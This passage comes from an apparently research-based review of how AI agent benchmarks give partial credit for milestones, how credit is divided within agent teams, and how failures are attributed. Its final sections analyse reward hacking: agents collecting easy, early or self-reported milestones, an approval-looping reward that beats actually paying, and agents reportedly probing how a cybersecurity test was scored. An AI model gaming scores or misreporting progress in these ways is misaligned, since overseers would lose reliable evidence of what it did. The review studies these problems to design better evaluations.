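| MiniMax M3 | 8.2% / 1.9% | 16.6% / 3.7% | 22.3% / 4.6% |

Raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps increased Opus 4.7's partial score by 9.3 points, and it completed one more task. Kimi gained 7.7 points but completed no additional tasks. For these models, the later steps mostly produced progress on tasks that stayed unfinished, as predicted. The pattern is weaker for Sonnet, whose completions grew about as much in the second extension as in the first.

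The flattening of the partial scores is harder to interpret because many runs ended before they reached the step limit. With a limit of 500, Opus 4.7 used 318 steps on average and GPT-5.5 used 95. Opus 4.7's progress per step hadn't slowed. It earned 15.4 points per 100 steps used, compared with about 13.5 when the limit was 150. This ratio is a crude cost performance index (CPI), with steps in place of cost, and it is about as stable as the CPIs of the defence contracts.

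Unlike teams on stalled projects, agents often stop without finding out whether they have finished, and allowing them more steps won't help when that happens. The chip designers knew they weren't finished because the prototype failed its tests, and they kept going until it passed. In the expense task, by contrast, one agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim with errors in its fields and documents missing. Every model the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

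### Newer systems

Scores have risen a lot since June. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard with a partial score of 77.7% and a completion rate of 44.3%. Its failed runs had an average partial score of 60%, up from 43% for Opus 4.8, so failures now tend to happen later in the work.

Across the 24 entries with a 500-step limit, partial scores and completion rates give almost the same ranking (the rank correlation, recomputed from the published scores, is 0.98). The two measures disagree on 13 of the 275 pairs of entries that have different completion rates. For example, Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting beat Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score (73.1% to 69.6%) but completed fewer tasks (33.3% to 39.3%). In all 13 pairs, the completion rates differ by at most six points, or about six tasks, so chance could explain any one of the disagreements. Partial progress is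 a good guide to which of two systems will finish more tasks when their performance is very different, but a poor one when it is close.

Completion rose faster with partial score among the stronger models. Between the weakest models and those with partial scores of about 49%, ten more points of partial score came with about five more points of completion. From there up to Opus 5, ten more points came with about ten more points of completion. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the two scores have to meet at 100%.

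These comparisons are rough. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, and the other entry has a partial score of 68.3% and a completion rate of 31.4%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, identifies this lower-scoring entry as Snorkel AI's own run. It also says that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run.

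Some developers advertise only the partial score, which is higher than the completion rate. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 72.6%, which Steel.dev lists as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of tasks Astra completes. Two other systems with partial scores of about 73% completed 28% and 33% of the tasks, so if Astra's subset is similar to the full benchmark, its completion rate is probably closer to 30%.

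### Telling passing runs from failing ones

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) tests whether a partial score can predict the result of a single run, which rankings of systems don't show. It covers 4,455 runs by agents that use software tools, some with written instructions for the kind of task they were given.

A language model wrote a checklist of 4 to 15 items for each of 87 tasks, using the task description and the official verifier but without access to any runs. It had to support every item with an exact quotation from the description. An LLM judge then read the log of each run and marked every item yes, no or undecided, without access to the official verifier's result. The score is the share of decided items marked yes.

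Qin and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated passing from failing runs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The checklist had an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge model gave each run a single overall score.

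That advantage is uncertain. On identical runs, the checklist scored 0.056 higher than an overall judgement, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The interval just includes zero, so the checklist is probably better, but the data don't rule out that the two methods are equally good. Even the checklist's 0.689 is modest. If there were no ties, the failing run would have looked better in nearly a third of the pairs.

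People also had trouble telling passing runs from failing ones. Five annotators read the logs of 96 runs without knowing the official results. On average, they rated progress at 8.86 out of 10 for passing runs and 7.88 for failing runs. Often the log doesn't show what is wrong with the finished file. In one spreadsheet task, an agent's log supported all nine checklist items, but the verifier rejected the file the agent saved.

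The checklist did better on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qin and colleagues paired a passing run with a failing run of the same task, and the judge could score both runs in 69 pairs. The passing run scored higher in 40 pairs, lower in two and the same in 27. In one failing run, the agent had to publish a small software package on a local server. It got the package's name, version and function right but never built the package for distribution or started the server. The run scored 0.67, which fits that failure well.

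On SWE-bench Verified, 58 of the 74 pairs were ties. Even if the passing run had won all 16 of the others, the equivalent of AUC, which counts each tie as half a win, would have been only (16 + 29)/74, or 0.61. The judge couldn't decide 42.1% of the items, and those it could decide were often too easy to separate the runs. In one pair, both runs got perfect partial scores by meeting all three requirements in the bug report, and only the project's own tests showed that one of the fixes didn't work.

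The checklist may be more useful for comparing two versions of an agent. Qin and colleagues matched runs with and without the written instructions. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so a success rate would show no effect there. In these pairs, checklist scores were more than 0.10 higher with the instructions 20.9% of the time and more than 0.10 lower 18.7% of the time. The researchers see these differences as effects that a pass-or-fail score hides. But the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and two runs of the same agent without any instructions might differ by as much. The researchers' check of how much scores change when the judge rereads the same log doesn't measure how much the agent's own work varies.

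### What nobody has measured in agent teams

All of these results come from single agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a mode that uses several agents at once, but Steel.dev notes that the company didn't report that mode's score on OSWorld 2.0. Teams also show a gap between partial scores and success, as in AgentWorld, but a gap measured at the end of a run doesn't show when progress stopped.

To test for a stall, researchers would have to save a team's work at regular points, such as every tenth of its step limit, and score each saved state with the final verifier. They could then check whether teams that were ahead at the halfway point were more likely to finish, and whether any milestones failed after having passed earlier. AgentWorld would suit this test because its runs already proceed in rounds.

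Ford and Sterman's simulation gives a reason to expect teams to stall more than single agents. Agents that work in parallel may build on one another's unchecked output, as the chip developers did, and errors may not surface until someone combines the pieces. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks and total number of steps to two teams, one whose members work in parallel and one whose members take turns and check the work they receive. If the simulation applies to agents, the parallel team should earn milestones faster at first but lose more of them at the end.

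## Which agent earned the milestone

Suppose one agent in the supplier-payment team finds the invoice, a second corrects the amount and a third sends the money. The team passes the payment milestone, but the pass doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Researchers call the task of dividing a team's result among its members credit assignment. Project managers avoid most of this task by deciding in advance who will get the credit.

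### One budget and one owner

In earned value management, every work package belongs to a control account, which covers one part of the product and one unit of the organisation. One manager is responsible for the account's budget, schedule and results. When a package is complete, the account earns the package's budget once, however many people worked on it. If two departments have to build a pump budgeted at 100 together, the planners might split the job into packages of 60 and 40, for example, because crediting 100 to each department would make the accounts add up to more than the project's budget.

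This rule keeps the total correct but can hide who did the work. Suppose accounts A and B each have a budget of 100 hours. A's engineers finish their own work in 100 hours and spend another 20 helping B, which then needs only 80 hours of its own. If the helpers charge their time to A, A's cost performance index (CPI) is 100/120, or 0.83, and B's is 100/80, or 1.25, so the account that helped looks inefficient. Charging the 20 hours to B would give both accounts a CPI of 1.00, but that depends on people recording their time accurately.

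Rework can mislead in the same way. If A delivers a faulty part and B spends 30 extra hours repairing it, A keeps its full earned value while B's CPI falls to 100/130, or 0.77.

Milestone scores would have the same gaps in an agent team where each milestone has a fixed owner. For example, the agent in charge of a payment would earn that milestone even if another agent had stopped it from sending the wrong amount.

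### Why a shared result gives weak incentives

Rewarding everyone for the team's result instead of measuring individuals gives each member too little reason to work hard when nobody can observe their effort, as the economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose five partners share their profit equally, and an extra hour of checking by one of them would add $100 to it. The hour costs that partner the equivalent of $40 in effort. The team would gain from the hour, but the partner would receive only $20 of the added profit and so has a reason to skip it.

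In general, a member with a share s of the result keeps working until

s × (value to the team of a little more effort) = cost of that effort to the member

The team does best if each member works until the value to the team of a little more work equals its cost to that member. Members will do this only if their share, s, is 1, but the shares add up to 1, so they can't all be 1. Holmström proved that no other way of dividing the whole result among the members solves this problem.

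His remedy needs someone outside the team who pays everyone in full if the result reaches the target and keeps the proceeds if it doesn't. A member who slacks off then risks losing all their pay. A final-outcome score works the same way, since one missed requirement reduces the whole score to zero.

Only part of this carries over to AI agents (the application is an inference from the theory). An agent loses nothing by working harder unless its designers penalize it for using tokens or time. In training, the reward is a number that designers can give to every agent in full, so the shares don't have to add up to 1. But the team's result still doesn't show what each agent contributed. If a team of five succeeds and all five get the same reward, training reinforces the agent that sent a useless message as much as it reinforces the one that solved the problem.

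### Counting one milestone several times

In MultiAgentBench, Zhu and colleagues track individual contributions with a milestone KPI. A language model follows the run, records when the team reaches a milestone and lists the agents that contributed to it. With N agents and M milestones, if agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, then

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

The top line of the formula counts a milestone once for every agent that contributed to it, so each contributor gets full credit. The table applies the formula to five agents with five milestones.

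| What the team did | Contributions counted | Partial score | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent completed one milestone | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| One agent completed all five | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| All five agents contributed to every milestone | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five contributed to three milestones and the team missed two | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All five contributed to one milestone and the team missed four | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

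A team that divides its work perfectly gets the same KPI as a team with four idle members or a team that missed four of five milestones. A team that finished only three milestones gets three times as much if every member contributed to each of them. Small contributions may also earn full credit. In the research scenario, a team can reach a milestone by improving an earlier set of answers, so an agent that polishes a colleague's work may get as much credit as the colleague.

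Rearranging the formula separates the two things it combines:

KPI = partial score × (average contributors per achieved milestone / number of agents)

For a single agent, the fraction in brackets is always 1, so the KPI equals the partial score. In a larger team, the fraction is below 1 unless every agent contributes to every milestone the team achieves. Teams that all reach 80% of their milestones, with one agent completing each milestone, would therefore have different KPIs: 0.80 for one agent, 0.27 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.11 for seven.

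Zhu and colleagues tried these four team sizes on research tasks based on 20 papers. As the teams grew, the score for the finished proposals rose but the KPI fell. They link the fall to the added complexity of collaboration. Unless all seven agents worked on every milestone, the fall is at least partly, and possibly entirely, arithmetic. Reporting the partial score and the average number of contributors separately would show whether the fall has any other cause.

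A simple fix is to split the credit for each milestone equally among its contributors, so that the agents' credits add up to the number of milestones achieved. With five agents and five milestones, an agent that did everything would get five credits and the others zero. Each agent would get one credit under perfect division of labour, but also if all five worked on every milestone, so the credits can't distinguish these two cases. An equal split also assumes that every contributor mattered equally.

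Whether a contribution mattered at all is a separate question, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks the evidence for answering it. Completed subgoals are the weakest evidence, because a subgoal can accompany success without causing it. Tracing which information a later step used is better, and the strongest evidence comes from changing something and running the team again.

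### Removing an agent

A removal test reruns the task without one agent and credits that agent with the drop in the score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this idea to train teams of agents, such as a Thinker that proposes the reasoning and a Solver that writes the answer.

The credits from removal tests don't have to add up to the team's result. Suppose agents A and B succeed together, for a score of 1. If the task needs both, removing either one reduces the score to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the total is 2. If either could have done the task alone, removing one doesn't change the score, so both get 0 and the total is 0.

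Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always add up to the team's score. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins the team, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time. When the task needs both agents, the second to join raises the score from 0 to 1. Each agent is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. When either agent is enough, the first to join raises the score from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2.

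| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Removal credit (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only A can do it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A can do it, but B spoils A's work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, −1 | 1/2, −1/2 |

Shapley values, like control accounts, count the result exactly once when dividing it. They also work with partial scores. An evaluator could divide each milestone's weight among the agents and total each agent's shares, and those totals would add up to the team's partial score.

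Removal tests are more useful, though, for deciding which agents should be on the team. A developer can drop one of two agents if either can do the task alone, but not if the task needs both. The agents' Shapley values are the same in the two cases, so they don't show whether one can be dropped.

Removal tests also require far fewer versions of the team. For a team of five, they require the full team and five teams of four, or six versions. Exact Shapley values require every possible group, which is 2⁵ − 1 = 31 versions (assuming that a team with no agents scores zero). For ten agents the counts are 11 and 1,023, and for the 20 agents in AgentWorld's largest teams they are 21 and 1,048,575. Evaluators can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, but with either method they must run each version repeatedly, because agents don't perform the same way each time. With 20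 runs of each version and success rates near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. That many runs per version would mean 120 runs for removal tests on a team of five and 620 for exact Shapley values, for a single task.

Fixed roles distort both measures. In SWE-Team-Bench, a team can't complete the procedure unless an agent approves the patch, so the approver would get credit for every completed procedure even if it approved patches without reading them. Replacing the approver's model with a weaker one would better test whether the approver's judgement mattered.

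### Changing one message

Removing an agent also changes what the other agents read. A solver that normally receives a plan would get none, and might do worse than it would with a mediocre plan. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting error in an agent's credit doesn't shrink with more reruns. Since the error differs from agent to agent, it can distort comparisons between them.

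Their method, C3, keeps the whole team. It goes back to the point just before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the run a few times after each one. Then

credit = average result after this message − average result after the alternatives

Suppose one plan succeeds in three of four continuations, and three alternative plans succeed in one, two and one of four. The first plan's credit is its success rate minus the alternatives' average rate, 3/4 − 4/12, or about 0.42.

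In a two-agent team solving maths problems, four continuations per message gave a ranking that correlated at 0.69 with one based on 16 fresh continuations. Two rankings based on 16 continuations each correlated at only 0.73, so increasing the number from four to 16 added little. A model trained to predict the credit without rerunning anything reached a correlation of 0.29.

Credit was harder to measure in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations after each of the first agent's messages into two halves, then compared how the two halves ranked the messages. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. From two agents to ten, the noise roughly doubled, while the real differences between messages shrank by a factor of about 25. With ten agents, the first agent's choice of message hardly mattered, so there was almost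 no credit to measure.

C3 can't be used to determine which agent earned a milestone, because it gives an agent zero credit when all of the agent's alternative messages work equally well, even if the team would fail without that agent. The method is meant for training, to work out which messages an agent should write more often. A two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave every message in a run the same score.

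The reruns are exact only if the log records everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory. Maths problems meet this condition easily. If a team has already sent an email or changed a customer's booking, the rerun needs a copy of the environment from the point where it starts, because restoring the text won't undo the action.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) applies a similar test to failed runs by single agents. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). On three of the four benchmarks, however, a model predicted how the corrected runs would end, and the runs were not carried out.

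The researchers ran the corrected code only on the fourth benchmark, a set of short programming tasks. Targeted repairs fixed 41.2% of the failures, while asking the model to revise its whole answer fixed 80.3%. The published counts for this benchmark don't quite add up. The targeted repairs changed less of the original, but a user who just wants working code would prefer the full revision.

### Naming the agent behind a failure

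All these tests require reruns, but a developer with one failed run may have only its log. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes how an invented fact or a misdirected message can pass through several rounds of interaction until nobody can see where the problem began. Failure attribution uses a model to read the log and identify the agent and step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard dataset for this. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer questions that require research. The aim is to find the decisive error in each attempt, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts took 84 hours to read the logs and label these errors, or about 27 minutes per failure.

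With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the right agent was to read the whole log at once, which succeeded in 53.5% of cases. Reading the log one step at a time was best for finding the right step, but succeeded in only 14.2%.

Three studies do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 turn each log into a graph of who passed what to whom, then search the graph and check its findings against the log. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used a model called Jev to examine how each agent used the information it received. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) worked backward from the final answer through the handoffs between agents. Its best result for naming the agent came from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

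The short logs in the table average about nine steps and come from teams that an algorithm assembled. The long logs average about 52 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. The GPT-4o row shows the best result from three methods for each column.

| Model | Given the correct answer? | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
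| Random guessing | No | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2025 | No | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | No | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jev, October 2026 | No | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | Yes | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

There are only 58 long logs, so the differences between the 2026 results in the last two columns could easily be due to chance. Across both kinds of log, the best systems now identify the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step about 47% of the time. Most of the improvement on short logs came from better models. When given the whole raw log at once, GPT-4o found the right step 13.5% of the time and Opus 5 found it 46.4% of the time, and the graph added another nine points.

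Accuracy drops again on longer runs. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

High scores on planted errors are weak evidence of performance on natural ones. Guo and colleagues found 80.9% of the errors that researchers had inserted into Magentic-One runs, but only 31.0% of those the agents made on their own, although the runs with inserted errors were shorter. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that naming planted errors is nearly a solved problem for single agents.

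One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows why it is harder to attribute a result to one agent in a team. A team had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. One agent's code correctly gave Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team passed the mistake on into its final answer, so several steps contain an error that only one agent introduced. In a project, the failure would be recorded against the account that delivered the answer.

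Attribution is more reliable across many failures than for a single one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods made many mistakes on individual runs, but they correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. That may be enough for a developer choosing which agent to improve first.

### Whether one step is responsible

These accuracy figures are calculated as if each failure had one right answer, but experts often disagree about the answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts differed on which step caused the failure. One expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code.

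Annotators seem to agree more when they have to choose a single agent and step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports first-round agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because agreement is still imperfect, some of the models' apparent errors are probably defensible answers, especially about the step.

Some failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by single agents in τ-bench. They looked for an action after which the correct steps could no longer produce the right database, and found one in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent stopped while success was still possible. By convention, the label for such a run is the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

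A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting by how much a method beats the best rule of this kind. Random guessing, the baseline in the table above, may be too easy to beat.

Fixing a correctly labeled step may not make the team succeed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this by correcting the steps their method identifies and rerunning the teams.

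### Whether milestones narrow the search

Zhang and colleagues doubt that more detailed benchmarks solve the problem. In their view, extra scores give developers more reference points, but developers still have to find the cause by hand.

Narrowing the search helps a model find the faulty step. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the agent first and then check only that agent's steps, its accuracy at identifying the step in long logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%. When Luo and colleagues let their model choose from every step instead of only those linked by handoffs, its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 42.4% on Who&When and from 23.6% to 20.7% on LongRCA. Neither study gave the model milestone results, so it is still an inference that milestones would help.

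Milestones should help most if the benchmark records when the team passed each one. Suppose a run of 156 steps has nine evenly spaced milestones, and the team passes the first four and fails the fifth. If the checks are reliable, the error is within a stretch of about 17 steps, and a random guess there would be right 6% of the time, compared with 0.6% across the whole run. In the presidents example, the team would pass a milestone for calculating the right pair and fail one for reporting it, which would point to the misreading.

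An unreliable check could lead a developer to look for an error in the wrong place. If the first agent had used a faulty list of birthplaces, and the milestone tested only that its code ran, the developer would search the steps after that milestone, even though the error came before it. OSWorld 2.0 and MAC-Bench check everything at the end, so a failed milestone shows which part of the result is wrong but not when it went wrong.

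However, even an undated list of milestones is useful for runs in which the agent stopped too early. Those 530 customer-service runs have no decisive step to find, but the list would show what the agent left undone. In a team where each milestone has an owner, it would also show which agent was supposed to do it. Researchers could measure the benefit by giving the same model the same failed logs with and without the milestone results and comparing how often it names the right agent.

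## What happens when the milestone score becomes a target

Milestone results help a developer find a fault only if nobody had an incentive to inflate them. Making a manager's career or an agent's training depend on the results creates that incentive, and there is usually some way to pass a milestone without doing the work it is meant to measure.

### Optimistic status reports

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that they wrote biased status reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to make the project look better than it was as to make it look worse, so over 40% of the reports were too optimistic. These figures appear in Capacity Building & Development's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), a reprint of a magazine article in which Keil and three colleagues draw on 14 of their own studies.

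In another of those studies, employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was enough time left to fix it. Early in a project there is nearly always time left, so early reports should be the least reliable. Managers also biased their reports more when the executive reading them had more power over their careers. Anandasivam and Premm, who surveyed 91 professionals on government computer projects, found more bias on projects that were large, important or poorly controlled.

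For example, some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September 2013 that the US government's health insurance website was on track. The site opened on 1 October with severe faults, many of which outside consultants had foreseen in March.

Much of this research relies on what people say about their own reporting or on how they respond to imaginary projects, so the percentages are rough.

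### Faults that teams hide

People can also hide faults from the colleagues who have to build on their work. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) takes its title from the nickname for a weekly meeting at a large defence contractor. Every team leader there knew their own part was late but kept quiet, hoping someone else would have to admit a delay first. Leaders risked being blamed for the whole project if they confessed, and they risked retaliation if they exposed a colleague.

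Ford and Sterman estimated the damage by adapting their simulation to a chip project that was planned for 39 weeks but took 69. They compared a version in which the teams revealed every fault they found with one in which every team except the final testers hid them all.

| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in week | 62 | 77 |
| Work done, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
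| Errors left in the product, as a share of scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

For most of the original schedule, the version with hidden faults appeared to be ahead. Then its reported progress fell for ten weeks as tests exposed the faults. Anyone comparing the two versions by partial score at the halfway point would have picked the worse one.

Concealment also reduced the benefit of working in parallel. Increasing the overlap between phases by 50% shortened the project by almost 30 weeks when teams were open, but by only 11 when they hid everything. These numbers come from a model of one project, so they are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

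### Contractors who price early work high

American highway contractors usually bid a price for each item of work, and the lowest total wins. Suppose a job has four items that each cost 25. A contractor could bid 40, 25, 20 and 15, which still adds up to 100. After the first item, the contractor would have 40% of the money for 25% of the work.

This practice is called front loading. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bid Analysis and Unbalanced Bids* (1988) explains that a front-loaded bid can amount to an advance payment, which the law prohibits. TxDOT's *8.1 CST Tabulate and Review Bids* states that Texas must reject an unbalanced bid if there is reasonable doubt that it will result in the lowest final cost to the state.

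The evidence on how often contractors front-load their bids is mixed. A 2012 study of 70 public works projects in Clark County, Nevada, found significant front loading. *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects* (Shrestha and Paliwal, 2026) examined 52 Texas road-surfacing contracts. The winning bids for traffic control, the first item, averaged 67.7% above the state's estimates, and those for the next two items averaged 15.6% and 39.7% below. Front loading would predict a steady fall relative to the estimates from the first item to the last, but the last two items, the asphalt surface and the road markings, averaged 2.3% and 8.3% above. Traffic control is also hard to estimate, so the state's figures for it may be inaccurate.

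An agent team normally can't set the weights of its own milestones. Strict front loading would require someone who both writes the milestones and benefits from the score, such as a developer who publishes a benchmark and then advertises a product's results on it. But if a designer happens to give early milestones too much weight, an agent can still earn that credit and stop early.

### Why measured work crowds out the rest

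Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a reward for one task can harm another. Suppose a worker spends m hours on a task the employer can measure and u hours on one it can't. The employer pays an amount a for each measured hour, and the cost of the effort, C, depends only on the total hours. The worker's gain is

a × m − C(m + u)

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one takes no extra effort and raises the worker's pay by a. However small a is, the worker earns the most by moving every hour. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by moving hours.

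Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good, objective measure of one task. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks that compete for the worker's time become harder to measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and writing to drill the skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students the answers to improve her own rating.

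An agent's limit on steps or tokens is like the limit on a worker's hours, though this comparison is an inference. The list of goals for MAC-Bench's Jinja task did not include keeping existing work intact, so an agent trained on that list would have no reason to spend steps protecting that work.

The theory and the project evidence suggest that agents will first game milestones that are easy, early or self-reported. An agent in training should learn soonest to collect the credit that takes the least effort. It can reach early milestones in almost every run, including runs that have no chance of finishing, and before any later test exposes a fault. If it reports its own progress, it can claim a milestone by writing one sentence. Partial scores should therefore rise in training before success rates do, and sometimes when success rates do not rise at all.

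The small model trained in DecArena fits this prediction, since its collaboration score rose while its success rate fell. But it learned by imitating selected runs, not by maximizing the score, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Comparing systems and training them

A milestone score puts little pressure on an agent to exploit the milestone list if developers use the score only to compare finished systems. But a developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one may still be choosing the version that exploits the list best.

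Training applies far more pressure. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm makes whatever behavior earned credit more likely. If the agent accidentally passes a milestone without doing the work in one run out of a hundred, training will make that more common, even if the agent has no intention to cheat.

Agents may also look for the scoring rule during an evaluation. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had tried to learn how the test was scored.

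### Rewards that pay for repeating a step

Designers who want to use milestones in training can choose a form of reward that prevents one kind of gaming entirely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that adding rewards of the following form never changes which behaviour is best:

extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

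The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state, such as the share of milestones achieved in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an invoice can be unapproved, approved or paid, and γ is 0.9. The agent can approve an unapproved invoice. It can then either pay the invoice, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, or cancel the approval. A naive designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time the invoice becomes approved. A careful designer instead gives the approved state a potential of 0.5 and the other two states a potential of 0. Approving then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and either paying or cancelling subtracts 0.5 from it.

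| What the agent does | Reward for payment only | Plus 0.5 for each approval | Plus potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves and pays | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Approves, cancels, approves again and pays | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Approves and cancels forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the naive reward, the agent does best by never paying the supplier. With the potential-based reward, each cancellation subtracts exactly the reward that the approval added, after discounting. Over a whole run, the potentials cancel out except for that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, this is the only form of extra reward guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best.

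The cancellation works only if the potential is zero when the run ends. If the agent approves the invoice and then gives up, it loses the credit for approval and its total is 0, the same as if it had done nothing. The purpose of a partial score is to give failed runs lasting partial credit, which a reward with this guarantee can't do. Such a reward can only help the training algorithm identify which steps improved the agent's position.

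Rewarding each milestone only once would also stop the loop, but agents could still favor an easy milestone over a risky attempt to finish.

### Milestone rewards for phone agents

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents that operate Android phones. In their method, ADMIRE, a language model turns a successful run into a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and updates the list when the agent finds a better route. The agent must reach the milestones in order. A program compares a text description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the two are similar enough.

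A successful run receives the usual reward for finishing, plus a bonus at each step that reached a milestone. In a failed run, every step receives a reward equal to the share of milestones the run reached, plus a bonus if that step reached one. The milestone rewards shrink during training, so finishing matters more and more.

The table shows success rates for two sizes of the same model. The agents trained on AndroidWorld, and MobileMiniWob++ tested whether their skills carried over to other tasks.

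| Reward used in training | Small model, AndroidWorld | Larger model, AndroidWorld | Larger model, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Final outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Step-by-step process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

ADMIRE scored highest in every column. Zheng and colleagues advertise a gain of over ten points on AndroidWorld compared with the original model, but the gain over training on the final outcome is 4.3 points for both model sizes. The percentages fit a set of 116 tasks, so the larger model completed about 51 with ADMIRE and 46 with the outcome reward. On the hardest tasks, the larger model's success rate was 14.3% before training, 9.5% after training with the outcome reward and 19.0% after training with ADMIRE, which correspond to three, two and four tasks out of 21.

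Removing the method's reward for partial progress in failed runs did the most harm. Updating the milestones mattered less. With a fixed list written by people, the larger model averaged 52.2% over the two benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for ADMIRE.

WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, has both a partial score and a success rate. Under one training algorithm, agents trained with the outcome reward, the process reward and ADMIRE had almost identical partial scores (80.5, 80.8 and 80.7) but success rates of 57.0%, 58.6% and 63.3%. A developer who looked only at the partial score would have seen no reason to prefer ADMIRE.

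Zheng and colleagues argue that process rewards are open to gaming, because a model grades each step and may reward actions that work but don't advance the task. Their results are consistent with this but don't demonstrate it, since a grader that makes random mistakes would also limit an agent's performance. ADMIRE may also be open to gaming, because its program matches descriptions of actions, and a well-described action could count even if it changed nothing on the phone. If the agent writes those descriptions, they are self-reports. ADMIRE's rewards also lack the potential-based form, so no theorem rules out gaming.

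### Removing the milestones before the end

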